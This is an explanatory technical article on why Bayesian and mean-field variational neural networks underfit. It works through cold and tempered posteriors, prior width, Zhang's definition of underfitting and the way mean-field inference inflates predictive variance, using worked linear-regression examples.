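# Why Bayesian and dropout-based uncertainty methods underfit neural networks

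## Bayesian neural networks and what underfitting means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match known answers, such as the correct labels for photographs. An ordinary trained network has one value for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible weight settings and averages its predictions over that distribution. When plausible settings give different answers, the average becomes less confident, and this drop in confidence is used to measure uncertainty. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, point to driving, medical diagnosis and finance as fields where a network that fails without warning can do serious damage.

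In practice, Bayesian neural networks often underfit, meaning they fit their data worse than ordinary networks of the same design. One proposed reason is that the same prior has to both regularise the network, which means keeping it from memorising its training examples, and express how uncertain the weights are. The prior is the probability distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data.

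### Ordinary training and weight decay

Take a network that sorts images into classes. Given an image $x$ and weights $\theta$, it outputs a probability $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ for each possible label $y$. The product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels of all $n$ training images is the likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, where $D$ stands for the training data. Ordinary training searches for a single $\theta$ that makes the following loss small:

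$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) + \Omega(\theta)$$

The sum is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of minus the log of the probability the model gives to the true answer. The other term, $\Omega$, is a penalty, most often weight decay, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. An optimiser lowers $L$ in many small steps and stops at one setting of the weights. Jospin and colleagues point out that this procedure discards every other setting, even those that fit well.

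Bayes' rule gives the penalty a meaning. Applied to weights, the rule is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The denominator does not depend on $\theta$. If the prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log prior is $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Dividing the negative log posterior by $n$ therefore gives $L(\theta)$ with weight decay of strength $1/(2n\sigma^2)$, up to a constant. The weights that minimise this loss have the highest posterior density and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

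So weight decay is a Gaussian prior, and a narrower prior means heavier decay. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that a Laplace prior produces a penalty on the weights' absolute values, while a flat prior produces no penalty. It also cautions that a MAP estimate is not fully Bayesian, because it involves no averaging.

### What averaging changes

The Bayesian prediction for a new input is the posterior predictive:

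$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

The right-hand side is the practical version: draw $S$ weight settings from the posterior, run each network, and average the outputs.

This changes the effect of the prior. The MAP estimate depends only on the location of the peak, but the average also depends on how much probability each region contains, so a broad region of mediocre settings can outweigh a narrow region of excellent ones. For example, if the training data do not constrain a weight at all, weight decay sends it to zero, where it does nothing. Under the posterior, the same weight keeps its entire prior distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. Every sampled network then has a new random value for it, and the predictions scatter on inputs where that weight affects the output. Raising $\sigma^2$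 to relax the decay therefore also adds randomness, whether or not it suits the problem.

An average prediction of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two sampled networks each give a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat. The label itself is uncertain, because the photograph is ambiguous or labellers make mistakes, and more training data would not remove that uncertainty. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the likelihood represents it. If one network instead gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from a lack of data, and more examples would rule out one of the networks. The spread of the posterior represents this second kind.

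In regression, the likelihood usually has a noise variance that the modeller can tune. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, point out that the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. They give the example of a two-class problem with a couple of points on the wrong side of an otherwise simple boundary. Someone who trusts every label will want a complicated boundary that bends around those points, while someone who expects labelling errors will prefer the simple one, and the data alone cannot determine which is right. Image benchmarks have very few wrong labels, and they argue that a Bayesian network underfits these benchmarks because it overestimates the label noise.

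### Stand-ins for the exact posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, since $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible weight setting. Four kinds of approximation are relevant here. Sampling methods generate a long random sequence of weight settings that, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the MAP estimate and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and uses the spread of repeated predictions to measure uncertainty. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and uses optimisation to search for the member closest to the posterior.

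The variational objective needs writing out. For a candidate distribution $q(\theta)$, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\right)$$

The expected log-likelihood is high when $q$ gives high probability to weights that fit the data. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior and is zero only when the two are identical. The ELBO falls short of $\log p(D)$ by the KL divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, so raising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The most common choice of $q$ is mean-field, which gives each weight an independent distribution, usually a Gaussian. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the KL term is a sum over weights, while the log-likelihood is a sum over training examples. The penalty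 for moving away from the prior can therefore be large when a network has far more weights than examples.

### Two ways of applying a temperature

A common repair is to sharpen the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1. There are two versions:

$$\text{cold posterior:}\quad p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \left[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T}$$

$$\text{tempered likelihood:}\quad p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta)$$

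At $T = 1$, the cold posterior and the tempered likelihood both give the standard posterior. At $T = 1/4$, both count each training example four times. The cold posterior also sharpens the prior, which for a Gaussian prior multiplies the variance by $T$. A cold posterior with prior variance $\sigma^2$ is therefore identical to a tempered likelihood with prior variance $T\sigma^2$. If $T$ approaches zero with $\sigma^2$ held fixed, the cold posterior collapses onto the MAP estimate. The tempered likelihood instead collapses onto the settings that fit the training data best, because the prior's penalty becomes negligible.

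In variational training, the temperature multiplies the KL term, so the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - T \cdot \text{KL}$. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth et al., 2020), which made the benefit of cooling widely known, proves that this objective targets the tempered likelihood, not the cold posterior. Variational and sampling results at $T = 0.1$ can therefore refer to different distributions.

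A tempered posterior is still Bayesian in the sense that it is the standard posterior of a different model, one that assumes less label noise. Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and $T = 1/2$. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68 rather than 1 and so are not a probability distribution over labels. Building on earlier work, Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, divides by 0.68 and moves that factor into the prior. This gives a proper likelihood, with probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. The new prior depends on the training inputs but not their labels, and it favours weights that give confident outputs.

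### Underfitting for a distribution over weights

For a single network, underfitting means that some other setting would do better on the training data and on new data. Zhang carries this over to distributions using two losses. The training loss averages the loss of the individual weight settings:

$$G(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[-\tfrac{1}{n}\log p(D \mid \theta)\right]$$

The test loss scores the averaged prediction on new examples:

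$$B(q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\right]$$

A posterior underfits if another posterior has both a lower training loss $G$ and a lower test loss $B$. The definition requires both because a posterior that lowers only the training loss may have memorised more of the training data. If the test loss falls but the training loss rises, the new posterior has reduced overfitting rather than underfitting.

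This definition ties underfitting to temperature. Increasing the exponent $1/T$ on the likelihood shifts probability toward settings with a better fit, and Zhang shows that the summed training loss then falls at a rate equal to the variance of $\log p(D \mid \theta)$ across the posterior. That variance is never negative, and it is zero only if the data had no influence on the posterior. Cooling the likelihood therefore always improves the training fit. If it improves the test loss too, the posterior at $T = 1$ was underfitting. The result is less deep than it may sound, because the training half of the definition is met automatically, but it does rule out reduced overfitting as an explanation for the cold posterior effect (the observation that predictions improve below $T = 1$). The proof concerns the tempered likelihood and exact posteriors. When the prior is cooled as well, the guarantee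 covers only the sum of the training loss and the prior's penalty.

Low accuracy is not enough to show underfitting. If the labels are coin flips, every method is right half the time on new data, and no other posterior would do better. High accuracy does not exclude underfitting either, which is why the literature relies on NLL and on calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Here are two networks on ten two-class questions:

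- Network A is 90% confident each time and right nine times: NLL 0.33, calibration error 0.
- Network B is 60% confident each time and right nine times: NLL 0.55, calibration error 0.30.

If B were the standard posterior and A a sharpened version of it, with a similar gap in training loss, B would be underfitting even though its accuracy equals A's. Calibration error is not enough on its own to compare networks. Arbel and colleagues warn that a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the class frequencies has a calibration error of zero. With two equally common classes, that classifier's NLL is 0.69, which is worse than either network above.

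Predictions can also be too wide around a good average. In regression with noise variance $s^2$, the training loss on one example is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(y - \bar f)^2 + \text{Var}(f)}{2s^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction over the posterior and $\text{Var}(f)$ is the spread of the individual predictions around it. A lost fit is an error in $\bar f$. Excess width leaves $\bar f$ on target and inflates only the variance, and it counts as underfitting under Zhang's definition only if a narrower posterior would also lower the test loss. The distinction matters for the repair. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior shrinks the spread and leaves the average exactly where it was, so it can cure excess width and can do nothing for a misplaced average. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can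 Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that the mean-field approximation can produce this excess width in linear regression, on inputs that resemble the training data.

*Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) uses a different definition, in which a Bayesian network underfits when its predictions on the training data differ significantly from those of the point estimate. This is easy to check because it needs no test set. But it assumes that the point estimate fits well, which is reasonable only when the labels contain little noise, as the paper states. With noisy labels, the point estimate may have memorised errors, and differing from it would be an improvement.

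Wenzel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why a posterior underfits. The prior may favour poor settings, the likelihood may assume the wrong amount of noise, or the approximation may differ from the true posterior. A better approximation helps only in the last case, because in the other two the true posterior is itself bad. Recent evidence suggests that the approximation is a large part of the problem. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found that the benefit of cooling varied far more with the inference method than with the choice among four simple prior families. However, they kept the settings of each prior fixed, so their comparison doesn't show how much the width of the prior matters.

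## Linear regression: one prior sets both the shrinkage and the uncertainty

Cheng and colleagues did not change the width of the prior, which links regularisation to uncertainty. This link is easiest to see in linear regression. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior has an exact formula, so approximation error cannot explain why the model does badly.

### One weight and four observations

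Take the model $y = \theta x + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $s^2$ and a prior on $\theta$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The formulas are shorter in terms of the prior precision, $\alpha = 1/\sigma^2$, so a high precision means a narrow prior. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i (y_i - \theta x_i)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\theta^2$$

The second term is weight decay. The whole expression is quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its mean sits at the minimum of the quadratic, and its variance is one over the curvature:

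$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \alpha s^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{\sum_i x_i^2/s^2 + \alpha}$$

Suppose there are four observations, all at $x = 1$, with an average $y$ of 2 and a noise variance of 1. Least squares gives $\theta = 2$. With the prior, the posterior mean of $\theta$ is $8/(4+\alpha)$ and its variance is $1/(4+\alpha)$.

If we add a second weight whose input is zero in all four examples, the observations contain no information about that weight. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

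| Prior precision | Posterior mean, first weight | Standard deviation, first weight | Standard deviation, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

A modeller who wants to fit the four observations closely would choose a prior precision of 0.25, but this leaves a standard deviation of 2 on the second weight. If the modeller also expects the second input to matter little, a precision of 4 would lower that standard deviation to 0.5, but it would also halve the estimate of the first weight. No single precision gives both a mean of 1.88 for the first weight and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the second. Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this conflict because the second weight goes to exactly zero at every precision in the table.

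Choosing the precision from the data doesn't help. A standard way to do this is empirical Bayes, which picks the prior that gives the observed data the highest probability. For these four observations, that prior has a precision of about 0.27, which gives the second weight a standard deviation of 1.94. All the evidence for that number comes from the first weight, so the inference is sensible only if the two weights are of similar size.

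The effect also adds up over weights. If there were 100 weights like the second one, and a new input had the value 0.1 in each of those places, the weights would together add $100 \times 0.01 \times \sigma^2 = \sigma^2$ to the variance of the prediction. At a precision of 0.25, this adds 4, compared with 0.24 from the weight that the data did constrain.

### A million weights

A standard Gaussian prior, with variance 1 on every weight, has its highest density at zero, so as a penalty it favours small weights. But in high dimensions, almost every random draw from it lies far from zero. The squared length of a draw is the sum of the squared weights, each of which averages 1. With a million weights, the sum is close to a million, so the length is close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The density at zero is about $e^{500{,}000}$ times the density at a typical draw, but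 the region near zero has so little volume that practically no draw lands there.

The MAP estimate uses the peak of this distribution, and averaging uses the width. In a linear model with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the examples can constrain at most 50,000 directions in weight space. The posterior equals the prior in the remaining 950,000. The MAP estimate is zero in all of those directions, while the component of a posterior sample in them has a length of about 975.

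A large length isn't harmful by itself, because the scale of the inputs matters too. If a new input points in an unconstrained direction, the prediction has a variance of 1 when the input has length 1, and a variance of a million when the input has a million entries of size 1.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, use a similar calculation to argue that cooling may help partly by compensating for having too few samples. In ten million dimensions, the average of ten draws from a standard Gaussian has a length of about 1,000, although the true mean is zero. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ reduces the length to about 316, so the colder samples give a better estimate of the mean of the uncooled distribution. The argument is exact for a linear model, where the average prediction is the prediction of the average weights, but only suggestive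 for a neural network.

In linear regression, the posterior's mean is also its peak, so the Bayesian prediction has the same centre as the MAP prediction, and the posterior's width only adds spread around it. In a classifier, the width changes the prediction itself. Suppose two equally likely weight settings give an image scores of 0 and 6, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 50% and 99.8% for the correct label. These average to 75%, while a single network with the middle score of 3 gives 95%. Averaging therefore raises the loss on that example from 0.05 to 0.29. A prior that is too wide can make a classifier fit worse in this way even when its posterior has the right centre.

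### Cooling with and without the prior

Cooling gives the modeller a second number to adjust, and the effect depends on whether the prior is cooled too. At $T = 0.1$ and a prior precision of 1, the one-weight example gives:

| | Mean, first weight | Variance, first weight | Variance, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cold posterior | 1.60 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Tempered likelihood | 1.95 | 0.024 | 1 |

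The cold posterior multiplies the precisions of both the data and the prior by ten. Their ratio stays the same, so the mean does too, but every variance falls by a factor of ten. The tempered likelihood multiplies only the data's precision, which goes from 4 to 40. The mean moves most of the way to 2, and the second weight keeps its prior width.

Tempering the likelihood therefore improves the fit without widening the prior on the second weight, as lowering the prior precision would. Cooling the whole posterior instead narrows the posterior on the second weight without shrinking the first weight any further.

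Either the cold or the tempered posterior can be worse than the standard one. If the true weight is 2, the standard posterior misses it by 0.9 standard deviations. The cold posterior has the same mean but a third of the width, so it misses by 2.8. If the true weight is 1.6 and the observations came out high by chance, the cold posterior is centred on the truth, but the tempered one has fit the noise and misses by 2.2 standard deviations.

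Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, derive the general version for any number of weights. With inputs $X$ and outputs $y$, the mean under a tempered likelihood is

$$\left(X^\top X + T\alpha s^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

so tempering weakens the weight decay by a factor of $T$. (The published formula has an extra $1/T$ in front of $X^\top X$, which is a slip. It would give a mean of 0.2 in the example above.)

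In regression, a conventional posterior can match a cold one if the prior precision and the noise variance are changed together. The posterior mean depends on them only through their product, $\alpha s^2$. Multiplying $\alpha$ by ten and dividing $s^2$ by ten leaves the mean at 1.60 and cuts the variance to 0.02, which matches the cold posterior exactly. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, prove the same equivalence for Gaussian process regression, which places the prior directly on functions and includes Bayesian linear regression as a special case. A modeller who can choose the noise variance can therefore set the shrinkage and the posterior variance separately, but here that means assuming that the labels have a noise variance of 0.1 rather than 1.

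Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how noisy the labels are. Adlam and colleagues drew a function from a known prior, sampled 100 points from it and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then ran exact inference with the correct prior over functions and three assumed noise levels. When the model assumed the correct level, 0.1, the test loss was lowest at $T = 1$. The best temperature was below 1 when the assumed standard deviation was 1, and above 1 when it was 0.01. Their version of tempering also rescales the noise in the predictions, so it directly corrects the wrong noise assumption.

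A standard classifier has no noise variance to adjust, so the scale of its prior sets the assumed reliability of the labels as well as the shrinkage and the uncertainty about the weights. Adlam and colleagues show this with a two-class Gaussian process whose scores have a prior variance of 1,000. Under that prior, two labels drawn for the same input disagree about 2% of the time at $T = 1$ and about 0.4% of the time at $T = 0.01$.

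### What a cold posterior effect proves

The previous section gave Zhang's result that tempering the likelihood lowers the training loss at a rate equal to a variance. The proof, which Zhang published in 2024 with Wu, Ortega and Masegosa, takes only a few lines. Write $\lambda$ for the exponent $1/T$ and $\ell(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of the whole training set, $\log p(D \mid \theta)$. The tempered posterior is

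$$p_\lambda(\theta) = \frac{e^{\lambda \ell(\theta)}\,p(\theta)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities integrate to 1. Differentiating $\log Z(\lambda)$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]$, the average log-likelihood under $p_\lambda$. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,p_\lambda(\theta) = p_\lambda(\theta)\left(\ell(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]\right)$$

As $\lambda$ rises, weight settings that fit better than average gain probability and the rest lose it. The total training loss, averaged over the posterior, is $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[-\ell]$. Multiplying both sides by $-\ell(\theta)$ and integrating gives

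$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[-\ell] = -\left(\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]^2\right) = -\text{Var}_\lambda(\ell)$$

The one-weight example confirms this. At $T = 1$ and a prior precision of 1, the expected total training loss is 0.72 above the lowest loss any weight can reach. The variance of the log-likelihood is 0.83, and the loss initially falls at that rate as $\lambda$ increases from 1. Tempering only the likelihood at $T = 0.1$ reduces the excess to 0.05. The cold posterior at the same temperature reduces it only to 0.36, because 0.32 of the excess comes from the misplaced mean, which cooling doesn't move.

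Zhang also derives the slope of the test loss, and this result is more informative. Imagine updating the posterior with one more real example, and averaging the outcome over all the examples that might have turned up. Let $\bar p_\lambda$ be that average. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,B(p_\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar p_\lambda}[-\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[-\ell]$$

where $B$ is the test loss of the averaged prediction. So a slight cooling helps on new data exactly when one extra example would, on average, improve the fit to the examples already in hand.

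If the true weight in the example is 2, a fifth observation at $x = 1$ would on average reduce the excess training loss from 0.72 to 0.61. Cooling therefore lowers the test loss, and the standard posterior underfits. If the true weight is 1, the fifth observation would raise the excess to 0.89, and warming would lower the test loss instead. The change from warming to cooling happens at a true weight of about 1.56.

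Because cooling always improves the training fit, whether a posterior counts as underfitting or overfitting depends only on the slope of the test loss. This classification is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that cooling is the best fix. With a true weight of 2, lowering the prior precision from 1 to 0.25 at $T = 1$ also reduces both the training and test losses, though it quadruples the variance of the second weight.

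On a single dataset, cooling can help even when the model is correct, so Zhang's conclusion that a cold posterior effect implies misspecification as well as underfitting is too strong. For example, cooling helps when the true weight is 2 and the prior has precision 1. That weight is two standard deviations from the prior's centre, which is unusual but possible. If the true weight varies as the standard posterior predicts, the slope of the test loss averages to zero. A benefit from cooling is therefore evidence against the model only if it is too large or too consistent to be due to chance. In image classifiers, the effect recurs across datasets and architectures, so chance is a poor explanation.

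Two limits matter for reading the experiments. The definition concerns the slope at $T = 1$, so it misses a posterior that improves only after much stronger cooling, a limitation that Zhang acknowledges. And the guarantee of a better training fit weakens when the prior is cooled too, because the slope of the training loss becomes

$$-\text{Cov}\left(\ell(\theta),\ \ell(\theta) + \log p(\theta)\right)$$

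which can be positive if the weights that fit best are ones the prior makes very unlikely. In linear regression it never is, since the mean stays put and the spread shrinks. In networks there is no such guarantee. Cheng and colleagues cooled the prior along with the likelihood throughout, so the theorem doesn't apply to their results. Zhang suggests that the same difference may explain why larger networks benefited more from cooling in the experiments that prompted the theorem, and less in Zhang's own.

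### Whether a tempered posterior is Bayesian

Wenzel and colleagues say cold posteriors depart sharply from Bayesian principles because they count the data more than once. Wilson and Izmailov replied in 2020 that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, whose likelihood is proportional to $p(y \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}$.

Wenzel and colleagues found a mistake in that reply. It leaves out the division by the sum of the sharpened probabilities:

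$$c(x, \theta) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}$$

Including this factor adds $\sum_i \log c(x_i, \theta)$ to the negative log posterior. Because the factor depends on the weights, the result is no longer the tempered posterior. The objection is correct for classifiers, but it doesn't apply to regression with a fixed noise variance, where the corresponding integral is the same for all weights. In that case, tempering only replaces the noise variance $s^2$ with $Ts^2$ and leaves the prior unchanged. (Zhang's text divides by $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, which is another error.)

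Wenzel and colleagues also looked for a way to make the claim hold. Squaring probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 leaves 0.32 unassigned, which could go to an extra label that never occurs. The algebra then works, but they reject the idea as "entirely non-Bayesian" because the modeller is certain that the extra label is impossible.

Zhang's construction, described in the previous section, avoids the impossible label by moving $c(x, \theta)$ into the prior. The algebra is right, but the resulting prior is strange. At $T = 1/2$, $c(x, \theta)$ is 0.98 for a network that gives probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.5 for one that gives 50% and 50%. Each training image therefore nearly doubles the prior odds in favour of the confident network, whether or not its answers are right. After 50,000 images, the odds have shifted by a factor of about $10^{14{,}600}$.

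Zhang correctly argues in defence that Bayes' rule for labelled data allows the prior to depend on the inputs, and that researchers assume otherwise only for convenience. But it is still hard to see why collecting more unlabelled photographs should make anyone so much surer that the right network is a confident one. Wenzel and colleagues, who use a re-weighted prior to justify dropout, admit that their result is in a sense vacuous, because re-weighting the prior can produce any posterior. Zhang's version is less arbitrary, since the factor comes from the likelihood and does not depend on the labels, but their warning still partly applies to it.

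Adlam and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, in classification, changing the prior is not directly equivalent to tuning the temperature. This does not contradict Zhang, because Adlam and colleagues were considering changes to the prior alone, while Zhang also changes the likelihood and lets the prior depend on the inputs.

The reinterpretation also doesn't explain how the usual experiments make predictions. Under Zhang's model with $T = 1/2$, a network output of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.94, so consistent Bayesian predictions would average the sharpened probabilities. The usual experiments, including Zhang's, sharpen the posterior but average the original outputs, a mismatch that Wilson and Izmailov had already pointed out. In the regression example, the cold posterior gives a predictive variance of 1.02 for a new observation if the noise variance stays at 1, and 0.12 if the noise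 variance is rescaled to match the cold posterior.

Wilson and Izmailov answer the charge of counting data more than once by arguing that empirical Bayes also uses the same data twice, to set the prior and then to update it, and few Bayesians object to that. They add that someone who knows the model is wrong has no reason to trust its posterior at $T = 1$. This seems the better defence of tempering, because it does not require belief in an odd prior. The temperature becomes a setting to tune on held-out data, like the strength of weight decay.

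### Where the link loosens

With enough data, the prior hardly affects the weights that the data constrain. If the example had 400 observations instead of four, the three prior precisions would give means between 1.98 and 2.00, all with a standard deviation of 0.05. Zhang found the same pattern in a linear model that assumed too much noise. Cooling clearly helped with 5 data points and helped far less with 50. The formula for the test loss predicts this, because one more example barely changes a posterior based on 50.

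*Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance when the sample is large and certain other conditions hold. But such agents start with almost no data. In the paper's tests on small video games, which ran each of five temperatures 50 times, colder posteriors performed better.

More data doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the second weight. After 400 observations in which its input is zero, its standard deviation is still 2, 1 or 0.5, depending on the prior. This limits an argument by Wilson and Izmailov that the scale of the prior is only a soft preference. They gave a network a prior so wide that random draws from it put most images in a single class, and this effect faded quickly from the posterior as they added 10, 100 and then 1,000 images. Their result is good evidence for the argument, but only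 for quantities that the images constrain. Kapoor and colleagues point to earlier work in which Bayesian networks did badly on shifted inputs because the posterior had not narrowed along some directions, and they note that very small datasets cause the same problem.

A modeller can also give each weight its own prior scale, since Bayes' rule does not require a shared one. With a precision of 0.25 on the first weight and 4 on the second, the example has a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the combination that no shared precision could produce. But the probability of the training data is the same for every precision on the second weight, so empirical Bayes cannot set it, and the modeller has to choose it from knowledge of the problem. In a network, the unconstrained directions are also mixtures of many weights and depend on the training inputs, so separate scales on individual weights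 give only crude control over them.

If the prior is right, the same prior width gives both the correct shrinkage and the correct uncertainty, so the two don't need to be set separately. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) tested this on data generated from a known Gaussian process and found that $T = 1$ was the best temperature for regression. This is guaranteed only for the exact posterior. Odgers and colleagues show that cooling can help a mean-field approximation even when both the prior and the likelihood are correct.

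## Treating weights as independent: too much uncertainty on familiar inputs

The best-known fault of mean-field inference is that its distributions over individual weights are too narrow. Margossian and Saul (2023) proved this for a Gaussian posterior in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*. The best mean-field Gaussian has the exact mean, but it never overestimates a weight's variance, and it underestimates at least one if any weights are correlated. Cooling a mean-field approximation therefore looks like the wrong fix, because a temperature below 1 narrows these distributions even further.

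Odgers and colleagues show why it can help anyway. A prediction's variance depends on how much each weight varies and on how the weights vary together. Mean-field predictions vary too much on inputs like the training data. Their proof covers linear regression with a correct Gaussian prior and the correct noise variance, so independence is the only false assumption.

### Two weights whose errors cancel

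Take a model with two weights, a prior precision of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Every training input lies on the diagonal, meaning that its two entries are equal, and the squared lengths of the inputs add up to 100. The outputs then depend only on the sum of the two weights. The data pin down that sum and contain no information about the difference. The exact posterior covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & -0.495 \\ -0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

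Each weight is quite uncertain, with a variance of 0.505, but their correlation is −0.98. If one weight is too high, the other is too low by almost the same amount. At a diagonal input of length 1, these errors nearly cancel, so the prediction has a variance of 1/101, or 0.0099.

A mean-field distribution has no correlations between weights that could reduce the variance of the prediction. If it kept the correct variance of 0.505 for each weight, the prediction at that input would also have a variance of 0.505, which is 51 times too large. Maximising the ELBO instead gives each weight a variance of 1/51, or 0.0196. This is 26 times smaller than the weight's correct variance, yet it still makes the variance of the prediction twice as large as it should be.

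Correcting the well-known fault would therefore make these predictions worse. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) prove that if the exact posterior has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of three things: the variances of the weights, their precisions, or the generalised variance, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. The standard objective matches the precisions. In the example, each weight has a precision of 51, with 1 from the prior and 50 from the data.

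### How the information gets diluted

The general formula uses the eigenvectors of the exact covariance, which are perpendicular directions in which the posterior varies independently. Let $\delta_k$ be the variance along direction $k$. Odgers and colleagues show that the best mean-field variance for weight $j$, written $d_j$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d_j} = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}}{\delta_k}$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight $j$ and direction $k$. For each weight, these numbers add up to 1, so $d_j$ is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. The exact variance of the same weight is the ordinary weighted mean, $\sum_k w_{jk}\delta_k$. In the example, the two variances are 0.0099 and 1, with equal weighting. Their ordinary mean is 0.505 and their harmonic mean is 0.0196.

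Mean-field inference understates the variance of each weight because a harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. But a harmonic mean is also at least as large as the smallest number being averaged, so in the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest, the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact one.

Adding weights makes this much worse. Suppose there are 1,024 weights, every input has 1,024 equal entries, and the inputs' squared lengths still add up to 100. The exact posterior is as narrow as before along the diagonal and keeps the prior variance of 1 in the other 1,023 directions. The mean-field approximation has to divide the data's precision of 100 among all 1,024 axes. This adds only about 0.098 to each weight's prior precision of 1, so each weight's variance is still 0.91.

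| | 2 weights | 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance, diagonal input | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Exact variance, perpendicular input | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variance, either input | 0.0196 | 0.91 |
| Temperature that matches the diagonal input | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Temperature that matches the perpendicular input | 51 | 1.1 |

All the inputs in the table have length 1. The temperatures are simple ratios because cooling the whole posterior multiplies every mean-field variance by $T$.

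The dilution depends on the angle between the data and the axes. If all the inputs lay along the first axis, the exact posterior would have no correlations and the mean-field approximation would be exact. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, study a cruder approximation that gives all the weights a single shared variance. With that approximation, the dilution happens whatever direction the inputs lie in, and the same example again gives 0.91.

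Odgers and colleagues state that the mean-field variance returns all the way to the prior as the number of weights goes to infinity. Their proof requires the total squared length of the data to stay bounded, or at least grow more slowly than the number of weights, but their statement omits this condition. If each entry instead keeps its size as more entries are added, the total squared length grows in proportion to the number of weights. Starting from the two-weight example, it would reach 51,200 at 1,024 weights. The mean-field variance at a unit diagonal input would then stay at 0.0196, far below the prior variance of 1. The approximation would still be poor, because the exact variance would drop to about 0.00002, making the mean-field value about 1,000 times too large.

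### From the diagonal to any training set

The same pattern holds for other training inputs, as long as the prior gives every weight the same variance. The exact posterior is then narrowest along the first principal component of the inputs, the direction in which they vary most. By the harmonic-mean argument, mean-field inference can overstate the predictive variance in that direction but cannot understate it.

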